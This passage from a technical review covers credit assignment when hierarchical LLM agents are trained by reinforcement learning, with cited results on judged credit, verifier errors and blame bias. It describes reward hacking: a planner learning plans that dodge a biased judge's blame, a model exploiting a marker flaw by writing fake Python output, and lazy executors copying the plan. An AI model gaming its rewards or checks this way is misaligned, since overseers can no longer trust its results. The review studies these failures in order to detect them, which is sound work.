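Training the planner raised average accuracy by 2.4 points on questions with images and by 1.7 on text-only questions. The trained planner had 8 billion parameters and the untrained one it replaced had 32 billion, so the benefit of training may be larger than these gains. But Qiao and colleagues report no comparison with joint training, so the results don't show whether training the levels in turn helped. Each level also had only one turn, so the executor learned to follow an untrained planner and had no chance to adjust to the trained one.

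The researchers also paired their planner with commercial models, which they couldn't train. GPT-5.4 gained 8.9 points on LiveVQA, which includes images, and 6.4 on HotpotQA, which is text-only. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained less than two points on each. Some of this improvement comes from the system's memory of past runs, which also grew during testing.

In *WebAnchor*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one model for both roles and trained the plan first. They found that the first step had a large effect on success. When they kept that step fixed and let the agent continue from it eight times, success was 24% to 31% lower after first steps they had classed as incorrect than after correct ones.

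In WebAnchor's first stage, a language model scores the initial plan on six qualities, such as whether it covers every condition in the question, and training applies only to the plan. The second stage trains the whole run on whether the final answer is correct. The table shows the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web.

| Training | Correct answers |
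|---|---|
| Whole run on the final answer | 44.0% |
| Plan only, on the judge's scores | 42.0% |
| Plan on the final answer, then the whole run | 43.3% |
| Plan on the judge's scores, then the whole run | 46.0% |

Splitting the training into stages didn't help this model when both stages used the final answer as the reward. The improvement came from giving the plan its own reward. But the planner trained only on that reward did worst, even though its plans scored well for matching the user's goal and for efficiency. An executor seems to need training on better plans before they improve its results. The 7-billion-parameter model did improve with staged training alone, from 6.3% to 9.3%, and reached 11.6% with the judge's scores.

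Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PilotRL*, trained the executor first, also within a single model. In stage 1, DeepSeek-V3 supplied the plans, and the reward combined format, following the plan and success on the task. In stage 2, the model wrote its own plans, and a score for plan quality replaced the one for following the plan. In stage 3, the reward covered only format and task success.

Stage 1 softens the feudal rule but keeps its central problem. If each part of the reward runs from 0 to 1, an executor that follows a bad plan and fails gets 2 out of 3, for format and obedience. An executor that ignores the plan and succeeds efficiently gets the same score, for format and success.

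Lu and colleagues compared several arrangements. The scores are averages over six benchmarks and three models.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Executor, then planner, then both | 69.6 |
| Planner, then executor, then both | 68.5 |
| All the rewards at once | 67.3 |
| Two separate models, with no joint stage | 65.7 |

The order made only about a point of difference. Training the levels in isolation did worst, which suggests that they need to adapt to each other, but that version also used separate models, so either change could explain the drop. Combining all the rewards isn't quite the same as ordinary joint training, because it still rewards obedience and good-looking plans at the end. DeepSeek-V3 scored the runs in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from learning what DeepSeek-V3 scores highly.

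### Training together with a judge

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *From Delegation to Coordination* that freezing the subagents prevents the two levels from adapting to each other. It can also create a mismatch if a developer trains an orchestrator with old subagents and then uses the updated model for both roles. Their method, LEAD-RL, trains a single model in both roles at once. The main agent receives the team's result, and a judge decides how much of it each subagent receives.

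For every question, the system makes four complete runs and calculates a team advantage for each, as GRPO does. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the question, the correct answer, and the subagent's instructions, report and evidence, then labels the report helpful, harmful or neutral. A helpful report gives accurate, supported information that advances the research, which can mean ruling out a wrong candidate. A harmful report makes a confident claim that would mislead the investigation. All other reports are neutral, as are any for which the judge's stated confidence is below 0.8.

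The label then works as a gate. If A is the team's advantage, the subagent keeps

- max(A, 0) for a helpful report,
- A for a neutral report,
- min(A, 0) for a harmful report.

Suppose two of the four runs succeed, so that the team advantages are +1 and −1.

| Label | In a successful run | In a failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |

LEAD-RL divides the result by the number of subagents in the run with a nonzero gated advantage, then multiplies it by a weight that falls from 0.4 to 0.2 during training. If a failed run has one report of each kind, the helpful subagent gets 0 and the other two get −0.2 each early in training. The main agent gets −1.

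The label here depends on whether the report helped, regardless of whether it did what the main agent asked. A subagent that notices a vague instruction and also covers 2025 can earn a "helpful" label, while one that follows the instruction and writes only about 2021 will probably get "neutral" and then be judged by the team's outcome.

Wu and colleagues separately applied three kinds of reinforcement learning to the same model, already trained on examples, and tested the resulting models on BrowseComp. Step counts are the number of critical steps per question.

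| Training | Correct answers | Harmful reports | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 72.5% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Main agent only, subagents frozen | 70.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| Both, with shared credit | 71.0% | 13.8% | 323 |
| Both, with judged credit (LEAD-RL) | 73.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

Sharing the outcome and freezing the subagents both left the system slightly less accurate than the starting model. LEAD-RL beat shared credit by 2.5 points but gained only one point over the starting model. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so each score has a typical sampling error of about 1.2 points, and the ranking is uncertain. LEAD-RL's saving in steps was much larger, at 24% compared with shared credit, even though the reward doesn't include speed. Wu and colleagues suggest that more reliable reports leave the main agent with less to recheck, but they didn't measure this.

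The frozen version isn't a fair stand-in for Kimi K2.5 because it had neither of the Kimi Team's bonuses. The drop in harmful reports is also weaker evidence than it looks, since the same judge supplied the training labels.

The judge may be wrong, and Wu and colleagues don't report checking its labels against human ones. The design limits the effect of its mistakes in two ways. The judge doesn't see the team's final answer, so outcome bias can't affect it in the usual way. And a label can only block an update, never turn blame into credit, so no single mistake can push a subagent in a direction that shared credit wouldn't have.

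Repeated mistakes by the judge are more serious. Suppose a certain style of report makes no difference to the answer and appears equally often in runs with advantages of +1 and −1. Under shared credit, these advantages cancel out. If the judge always calls such reports helpful, the penalties disappear but the credit remains, so the subagents will learn to write more of them.

The judge also needs the correct answer, which a developer doesn't have when the only feedback is a user's rating. And it protects only the subagents, so the main agent still takes the full penalty when a misleading report ruins a well-planned run.

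### Separate baselines for each role

Joint training has a further complication when runs contain different numbers of subagents. In *DAGent* (2026), Liu, Sun and Tan describe an orchestrator that adds a few subtasks at a time and calculates advantages separately for each role:

advantage = (reward − average for this role) / (standard deviation for this role).

Suppose two runs succeed with two executors each, and two fail with eight executors each. The orchestrator succeeded in half of its runs, so its average is 0.5 and its advantages are +1 and −1. Only four of the 20 executors were in successful runs, so the executors' average is 0.2 and their advantages are +2 and −0.5. If the orchestrator and executors shared one average, the executors in the long failed runs would pull down the orchestrator's baseline.

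This puts each role on its own scale, but both still learn from the same final result. In a successful run, Liu and colleagues give a reward of 1 to each executor whose output reached the final answer, directly or through other executors, and 0.5 to the rest. In a failed run, every executor gets 0. The orchestrator also loses points for invalid plans, such as ones that repeat a subtask.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, these two additions raised the average score on three research benchmarks from 53.3 to 56.2. Giving every executor full credit lowered it to 54.3. Giving unused executors no credit lowered it to 51.5, perhaps because searches that hit a dead end in a successful run were then scored the same as failures. The comparison doesn't test the separate baselines, because every version had them.

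Liu and colleagues call their rule a structural proxy for contribution, and it can be wrong. A search that rules out a tempting wrong answer may never feed into the final answer, and a misleading report that the orchestrator later corrects may still get full credit. But the rule needs no judge, so it can't pick up a judge's preferences.

### Which conditions favour each approach

Separate rewards work best when someone can easily check whether the executor did as the planner asked, and when the same executor will serve many tasks, as with a robot that moves to given positions. They suit a research subagent poorly, because its instructions are often vague and it sees evidence that the planner lacked when writing them. Rewarding such a subagent only for obedience would waste much of its usefulness.

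Freezing the executor makes sense when the developer can't change it, or when it is already good enough that most of the possible improvement lies in planning. The planner then learns the value of plans for the executor it has, which is what it needs to learn. But if careless execution causes most failures, freezing the executor prevents the most needed changes.

Training the planner and executor in turn suits a developer who needs both to improve but can't reliably divide credit within a run. If the executor can't yet follow a plan, it should probably be trained first, because otherwise good and bad plans will both fail. There is little evidence for this order, and a final stage that trains both together may matter more.

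Joint training with divided credit is most promising when the executor's work arrives in separate pieces that a judge can check, such as subagents' reports, and when the right way to plan depends on skills the executor is still learning. Before relying on this method, a developer should compare the judge's labels with human labels separately for each kind of report. If the judge fails that check, training the planner and executor in turns is safer.

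## What happens when blame is systematically misplaced?

Any judge that divides blame between a planner and an executor will sometimes blame the wrong one. Mistakes unrelated to the plan mainly slow training down. But if the judge makes more mistakes on some kinds of plan than on others, the planner learns to write plans that escape blame, and more data reinforces this behavior.

In the running example, plan A succeeds in 70% of runs and plan B in 50%. Suppose a developer gives the planner a penalty of 1 for every failure that the judge blames on it. A plan's expected penalty is then its failure rate times the share of its failures that the judge blames on the planner.

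| The judge blames the planner for | Cost of plan A | Cost of plan B | The planner learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of failures under both plans | 0.15 | 0.25 | A |
| 50% of A's failures and 25% of B's | 0.15 | 0.125 | B |
| 80% of A's failures and 20% of B's | 0.24 | 0.10 | B |

If the planner's share of the blame is the same for both plans, A ranks higher because it fails less often. B ranks higher once the planner's share for A is more than about 1.7 times its share for B. This could easily happen if A is a short instruction and B is a long list of steps, because a judge can always call a short instruction vague and can usually find a step in a long list that the executor got wrong. In the 80-20 case, with 100 runs of each plan, B ranks higher more than 99% of the time.

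Adding a reward of 1 for each success puts A back in front, at 0.70 − 0.24 = 0.46 against 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. If a is the share of A's failures that the judge blames on the planner and b the share of B's, B now wins only when

0.3a − 0.5b > 0.2.

A judge that never blames the planner for B's failures would have to blame it for more than two thirds of A's. If the judge blames the planner for 80% of A's failures, it has to blame the planner for less than 8% of B's. If it blames the planner for 20% of B's failures, even blaming the planner for all of A's gives only a tie.

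This protection depends on how the developer combines the two signals. In the 80-20 case, a penalty above about 1.43 for each failure blamed on the planner reverses the ranking again. Discarding the runs that the judge blames on the executor, perhaps to clean the planner's data, also reverses it. A then succeeds in 70 of its 94 remaining runs (74%), and B in 50 of its 60 (83%).

### Random and patterned errors in training

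Most of the evidence on how such errors affect training comes from verifiers, the programs or models that mark answers right or wrong. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of verifier errors. If a verifier accepts a fixed share ρ⁺ of bad outcomes and rejects a fixed share ρ⁻ of good ones, then

expected gap in scores = (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × true gap.

If both error rates are 10%, a 20-point gap shrinks to 16 points, as in the earlier example of a reward model with random errors. The ranking reverses only if the two rates add up to more than 100%. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) covers the related case of noise that averages zero and doesn't depend on what the agent did. Such noise doesn't change the average update of a basic policy-gradient method.

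Models can often tolerate a lot of randomly misplaced blame, but not always. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a maths benchmark after researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions, compared with 76% when they flipped none. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%.

Errors with a pattern can do far more damage than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on decimal arithmetic and deliberately introduced errors into the marking. With correct marking, accuracy reached 86%. When the marker also accepted every answer that contained "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64%. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code with invented output, and accuracy fell below 1%. The error rate at the start of training didn't predict the damage, which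 depended on how often the model already used the word and how much better its answers scored when it did.

For a planner, the equivalent of "python" is any feature of a plan that makes its failures look like the executor's fault.

Egashira and colleagues found that wrongly rejecting good answers was less harmful. When the marker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model dropped the format, and training was only delayed. This gives little reason to expect the same for a planner, because the model lost nothing by dropping the format. If the judge wrongly blames the planner for A's failures, the planner can avoid the blame only by giving up the better plan.

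### Where a consistent bias can come from

One source of misplaced blame is the role that the developer gives the judge. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 invented failures involving a planner and an executor, each with two plausible explanations. They asked each model whether the fault was internal or external to the agent, once in the role of the agent that had acted and once as an outside reviewer. Changing the role changed the answer in 26% to 39% of cases, depending on the model. In most of those cases, the model blamed circumstances when it was in the agent's role and blamed the agent when it was the reviewer.

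The cases were ambiguous by design, so the result doesn't show which role was wrong, or how often answers would change for ordinary failures. It does suggest that a developer who asks the executor to explain its own failures will assign more blame to the planner than one who asks a reviewer.

The same concern applies to the system that learns from subagents' requests for help. Feng and colleagues describe how the orchestrator's underlying model decides whether a request exposes a mistake by the orchestrator. The check is sensible, because a user who changes the task halfway through can also cause such a request. But it would be worth asking that model the same question in both roles.

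Agents' reports can bias a judge too. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain of six agents and planted one defect at a time, equally often at each of the first five links. An auditing model then read the agents' reports, which could include a line naming the step where the agent thought the problem had started.

With GPT-4.1 Mini as the agents, no report named the true origin in about 60% of episodes. In those episodes, the auditor found the origin only 4% of the time, compared with 60% when it read the original documents instead of the reports. The agents constantly named the first link as the origin. If hierarchical agents have the same habit, they will blame the planner too often, because it always acts first.

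Deleting only the line with the suspected origin raised the auditor's accuracy by 41 points when the agents' suggestions were wrong and lowered it by 15 when one was right. On those figures, deleting the line improves overall accuracy if the suggestions are wrong in more than about 26% of cases. The trade-off varies with the setting, as removing correct suggestions did not clearly lower accuracy in a second test, on software delivery.

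Sometimes an agent fails because the task itself is defective. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang study failed runs of coding agents and separate the agents' errors from defects such as ambiguous specifications, unreliable tests and broken environments. They warn that training on a defective task as if the agent had made a mistake will corrupt the policy.

The harm again depends on whether the defect affects all plans equally. If a broken environment makes every attempt fail, GRPO gets no learning signal from the task, and the only harm is wasted computing time. If an ambiguous task has tests that accept only one reading, plans based on another reasonable reading always fail, so the planner learns to guess which reading the test's author had in mind.

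Hu and colleagues' system, AutoTriage, gives a judge a sandbox where it can run the code and the tests. The best version agreed with human labels almost as well as people agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.833 against 0.929 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Weaker judges consistently blamed the task too often and built plausible defences of the agent. A developer who used such a judge to remove defective tasks would also remove real failures that the agent should learn from.

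Another version of *Verifying the Verifiers* covers 158 labelled failures from two benchmarks and finds that the share of defective tasks differs significantly between the benchmarks. A correction that works on one set of tasks may therefore be wrong for another.

### What should each kind of mistake teach?

Blame can be misplaced in four ways, and each should push the planner or the executor toward a particular bad habit. Researchers have observed parts of these patterns, but the full chain from misplaced blame to bad habit is still mostly a prediction.

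| Mistake | Expected habit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Blaming the planner for a weak executor | Timid or over-detailed plans | Timid subgoals probably observed in robots; over-detailed plans predicted |
| Crediting the planner for the executor's rescue | Careless plans | Undeserved reward observed; growing carelessness predicted |
| Blaming the executor for a bad plan | Ignoring instructions | Predicted; agents do depart from plans, but the cause is unknown |
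| Crediting the executor for an easy plan | No gain in skill | Executors that do less observed; loss of skill predicted |

If a weak executor ruins 30% of runs whatever the plan, blaming the planner lowers every plan's score by a similar amount, and subtracting the average score during training removes most of the effect. The planner learns to avoid ambitious plans only if they fail more often. Avoiding them is correct if the executor is frozen, but a mistake if the failures have a temporary cause. In the robot experiments with Hierarchical Actor-Critic, the planner probably learned to set subgoals too close to the robot because it was penalized for the executor's random exploration.

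The kind of judge described above, which excuses the planner whenever the executor has broken an explicit step, would lead to over-detailed plans. The planner could reduce its penalty by adding steps, even if they left the executor less discretion.

Si and colleagues describe how a poor plan can receive a high reward when a capable executor rescues it. Suppose a careful plan would succeed 80% of the time and a careless one 40%, but the executor rescues nine out of ten failures. The success rates become 98% and 94%. If the careless plan is shorter, a five-point bonus for short plans would then give it the higher reward.

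A careless plan is almost as good as a careful one if the executor can rescue it without extra time or resources and won't be replaced. It causes problems when rescues take time that the reward doesn't count, or when a weaker executor takes over. These problems differ from the serial collapse and spurious parallelism in *Kimi K2.5*, where the orchestrator stops delegating or creates subagents with nothing useful to do.

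**Blaming the executor for a bad plan.** In the earlier example of obedience, an executor that can't tell good instructions from bad ones does better to ignore them all once more than 44% are bad. If it learns early in training to ignore them, the planner's later improvements will have little effect on the results, so the planner will get little credit for them.

*JoMoHa* (2026) warns of a similar loop. It trains one model, the Engineer, to write the instructions and other scaffolding that a second model, the Solver, uses. Poorly matched scaffolding can distort the experience the Solver learns from, so worse guidance and a weaker Solver may reinforce each other.

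Agents do depart from their plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, a model wrote a plan, then acted one step at a time with the plan in its prompt. A program checked whether the run contained the plan's steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. On household tasks, web tasks from Mind2Web and software repairs, 12% to 45% of runs kept the declared order, depending on the model and benchmark. On WebArena, another web benchmark, the range was 42% to 68%.

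Longer plans survived less often. On the household tasks, 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps survived, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven did.

The study trained no models, so it can't show whether misplaced blame taught these models to depart from their plans. They may instead lose track of a long plan, or notice that a step has become unnecessary. The measurement is also rough. The program agreed only weakly with two human annotators (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34), and the annotators agreed with each other only slightly more (0.35).

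The findings matter more for explaining why blame is misplaced than for showing what happens when it is. Suppose the executor follows its plan in a quarter of runs and otherwise acts the same whatever the plan says. A 20-point difference between two plans then shrinks to five points, and a developer needs about 16 times as many runs to detect it. If the executor abandons long plans more often than short ones, the error also varies with plan length, because the results of long plans mostly reflect the executor's improvisation.

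Judging the plan by reading it wouldn't solve this. On the household tasks, a model's ratings of individual plans were almost unrelated to success, with correlations no stronger than 0.18. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash received its plans only as text, the plans scored 2.84 out of 3, but it succeeded 48% of the time. With an executor that worked through a plan's subgoals one by one, it succeeded about 84% of the time, although the plans scored slightly lower. A judge that saw the well-written plans and the failed runs would probably blame the executor. It would often be right in this case, but it would also excuse the planner when a plan reads well but can't work.

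**Crediting the executor for an easy plan.** The closest observation comes from *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which studied ReMA, a system for maths problems in which a "meta-thinking" agent plans and a reasoning agent calculates. Both agents learn from the final answer, and every turn in a run gets the same credit.

During training, the reasoning agent became what the researchers call lazy. It often copied or summarised the planner's message, or returned nothing. To measure the agent's influence, the researchers hid each of its messages from the model and checked how much the model's prediction of the next message changed. The reasoning agent's influence rose slightly, then fell almost to zero as the planner took over the reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter version of ReMA averaged 52.0 over seven maths benchmarks, compared with 55.1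 for a single agent trained in the ordinary way.

Shared credit lets an agent be lazy, because copying a correct solution earns the same reward as working one out. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* also finds a more specific cause in the training formula, which divides each run's update by its number of turns. If a two-turn run and a six-turn run both succeed with an advantage of +1, each turn gets 1/2 in the shorter run and 1/6 in the longer one. Lazy runs are shorter, so training reinforces each turn of a successful lazy run more strongly.

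According to the paper, the shorter run also gets the smaller penalty when both fail. But the formula gives the shorter run the larger penalty, −1/2 per turn against −1/6 for the longer run, so the bias favors lazy runs only when they succeed.

Removing the division reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The researchers therefore also gave each message credit for its influence on the next one, and let the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. The full system scored 58.4. Influence is an imperfect measure of usefulness because a misleading message can also be influential, but the reward for a correct answer limits this problem.

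These results show that the executor did less, but not that it lost skill. ReMA's two agents are one model with different prompts, and the model could still solve problems in its planning role. To test for lost skill, a developer could give the trained and untrained executors plans that leave them real work to do, then compare how often each succeeds.

Later work describes the same weakness in other teams. Zhang's survey of work on teams of agents lists free-riding as a recurring failure under shared reward, and *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) argues that shared rewards can reinforce redundant or harmful behaviour. It proposes scoring each agent by how the result would change without its contribution, so an executor that copies the plan would receive almost no credit.

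### Which executor is the right yardstick?

Some disagreements about blame don't come from anyone's mistake. Suppose a third plan, C, always succeeds when executed carefully but only 20% of the time when executed carelessly.

| | Careful execution | Careless execution | Today (careful half the time) | After an upgrade (always careful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 90% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Plan C | 100% | 20% | 60% | 100% |

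Plan A is better today, but plan C becomes better once the executor is careful in more than 75% of its runs. If the planner picks C today and the run fails, a developer who judges the choice by the current executor will blame the planner for not choosing A. A developer who judges it by how a careful executor would perform will blame the executor, because C never fails when executed carefully.

The second standard also skews the planner's choices. A judge that blames the executor for every careless failure never penalizes the planner for choosing C, but choosing A brings a penalty of 0.05 per run because 10% of careful runs fail. A planner trained only on blame will therefore choose C and deliver worse results until the upgrade. If the planner also receives a reward of 1 for each success, A scores higher than C, at 0.65 to 0.60.

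The case for using the present executor is that it produces the results people get. An upgrade may never come, and "a better executor" could mean different things. Plan C would be best with a more careful executor, but another plan might be best with one that has better search tools.

Some direct evidence supports training a planner with the same executor it will later work with. The planner in *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) learned from plans that Llama 3.1 8B had carried out. It also helped other executors, but on a few tasks it did no better than an earlier planner, which the paper attributes partly to the change of executor. The planner helped more when the executor that scored its plans during training was also used in the final test.

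In a self-driving car, the planner can depend closely on the executor. The planners in *Plans Are Not Executions*, by Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), predict what will happen if the car follows each of many possible paths, then choose the best one. A separate controller steers the car. If a new controller turns more slowly than the one the planner implicitly learned about, the same planned path leads to a different movement, and the planner's predictions are wrong even if neither part is faulty on its own.

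One repair is to work out the path the car will actually follow and give the planner that path instead of the planned one. Across ten unfamiliar controller settings, this raised the driving score by only 0.048 points out of 100, because the planner treated the actual path as another plan for a controller to carry out. The ExecutionBridge system instead learns how the controller behaves from examples of planned and actual paths, and corrects the planner's predictions. In the standard test, it raised the scores of three planners by 0.3 to 0.6 points, from starting scores of 88 to 89. The gains were much larger in difficult scenes.

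Replacing a subgoal with the place the executor reached, as Hierarchical Actor-Critic does, may still be useful in training. The driving planners were frozen, so they couldn't learn what the new kind of input meant.

Judging plans by how a better executor would carry them out makes the most sense when the executor is still learning. A careful run of plan A scores 20 points above the plan's average, and a careless one 20 points below. With plan C, the differences are 40 points, so the executor gets twice as strong a signal to be careful. A planner that always picks A gets the best results now but slows the executor's improvement, which would make C worthwhile. A planner fitted closely to one executor may also do badly with the next, as CONDUCTOR did when its workers changed.

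If the developer can't retrain the planner, C is the better choice only if the upgrade arrives in the first half of the planner's time in use, because C is ten points worse before the upgrade and ten points better after it. If retraining is cheap, the developer can use A now and switch to C later, which beats either plan alone. In that case, it makes sense to choose the plan users get by how well the current executor carries it out, and to try C in a small share of training runs. ExecutionBridge points to another solution, which is to give the planner information about its executor so that it can learn when to choose each plan.

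### Checks that expose the bias

A developer should make sure the failures are real before testing the judge. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises ruling out broken dependencies, unreliable tests and badly formed tasks before blaming an agent. It also warns that agreement among several weak judges isn't proof, because they may share a bias.

The developer can plant known faults in successful runs by damaging either the plan or its execution. In the semiconductor example, one version would remove "2025" from the instruction, and another would keep the instruction but replace the correct figures in the subagent's report with wrong ones. If the damaged run fails, the developer knows where the fault is.

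Suppose the judge blames the planner for 90% of planted plan faults and, wrongly, for 30% of planted execution faults. These rates can correct its verdicts on ordinary failures:

true share of plan faults = (share it blames on the planner − 30%) / (90% − 30%).

If the judge blames the planner for 60% of ordinary failures, the planner was actually at fault in about 50%. The developer should measure both rates separately for each kind of plan, because averaging over plans A and B could hide the skew that makes the planner learn B.

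Researchers already plant faults in large numbers. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each of which exactly repeats a successful run up to the point where a fault is added. *AgenTracer* (2025) trains a model on planted faults and corrections to real failures so that it can assign blame.

Planted faults can be easier to spot than natural ones. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple program that scores the words of each step without comparing it to other steps. It still found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs in two of the systems in Who&When Pro. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a similar program found 66% of planted faults but only 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of planted faults and 55% of natural ones. Some of the difference in the program's results may come from the tasks, because all the coding failures in AFTraj were planted and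 most of the natural failures came from other kinds of task.

Judges trained on planted faults can learn the wrong clue. In one system, the agent's written reasoning always stopped after the planted fault. Judges trained on those runs scored almost 100%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the fault. Judges without that training lost at most nine points. A developer who plants faults should therefore vary such surface details to see whether the verdicts change, and should include some natural failures labelled by people.

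The developer can re-run failed held-out tasks with the original plan and the usual executor, with the original plan and a better executor, and with a different plan. The first is an essential control because many failures disappear by luck on a second attempt. The figures below are the success rates for fresh runs in the running example.

| Plan in the failed run | Same plan and executor | Same plan, careful executor | Other plan, same executor |
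|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| Plan B | 50% | 60% | 70% |

For A's failures, a better executor adds 20 points, while changing the plan lowers the score. For B's failures, changing the plan adds 20 points and a better executor adds only 10. A judge that mostly blames the planner for A's failures and the executor for B's is therefore wrong about both. The tasks should be new to both the planner and the judge, since either may have learned the answers to tasks it was trained on.

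**The developer can compare blame rates across kinds of plan.** This check needs no extra runs, but different rates don't prove bias, because some plans really are worse. The developer also needs an independent estimate of what the rates should be. In the running example, 17% of A's failures happen despite careful execution, compared with 40% of B's. A judge that blames the planner only for those failures would blame it more often under B. If the judge instead blamed the planner for 80% of A's failures and 20% of B's, that would be a clear warning, and 20 failures of each plan would usually be enough to reveal it. To detect a difference of 20 points reliably, the developer would need about 100 failures of each.

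The overall score can hide such differences. On Aegis, a benchmark for identifying which agents in a team were at fault, Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent scored 49% on a common measure that gives partial credit, close to GPT-4.1's 50%. When only an exactly correct set of agents counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 21%.

The developer also needs to repeat the checks as training goes on. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a verifier correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. A judge of blame could go out of date in the same way, so the developer should draw each new sample from the current planner's plans, including any style that has recently become more common.
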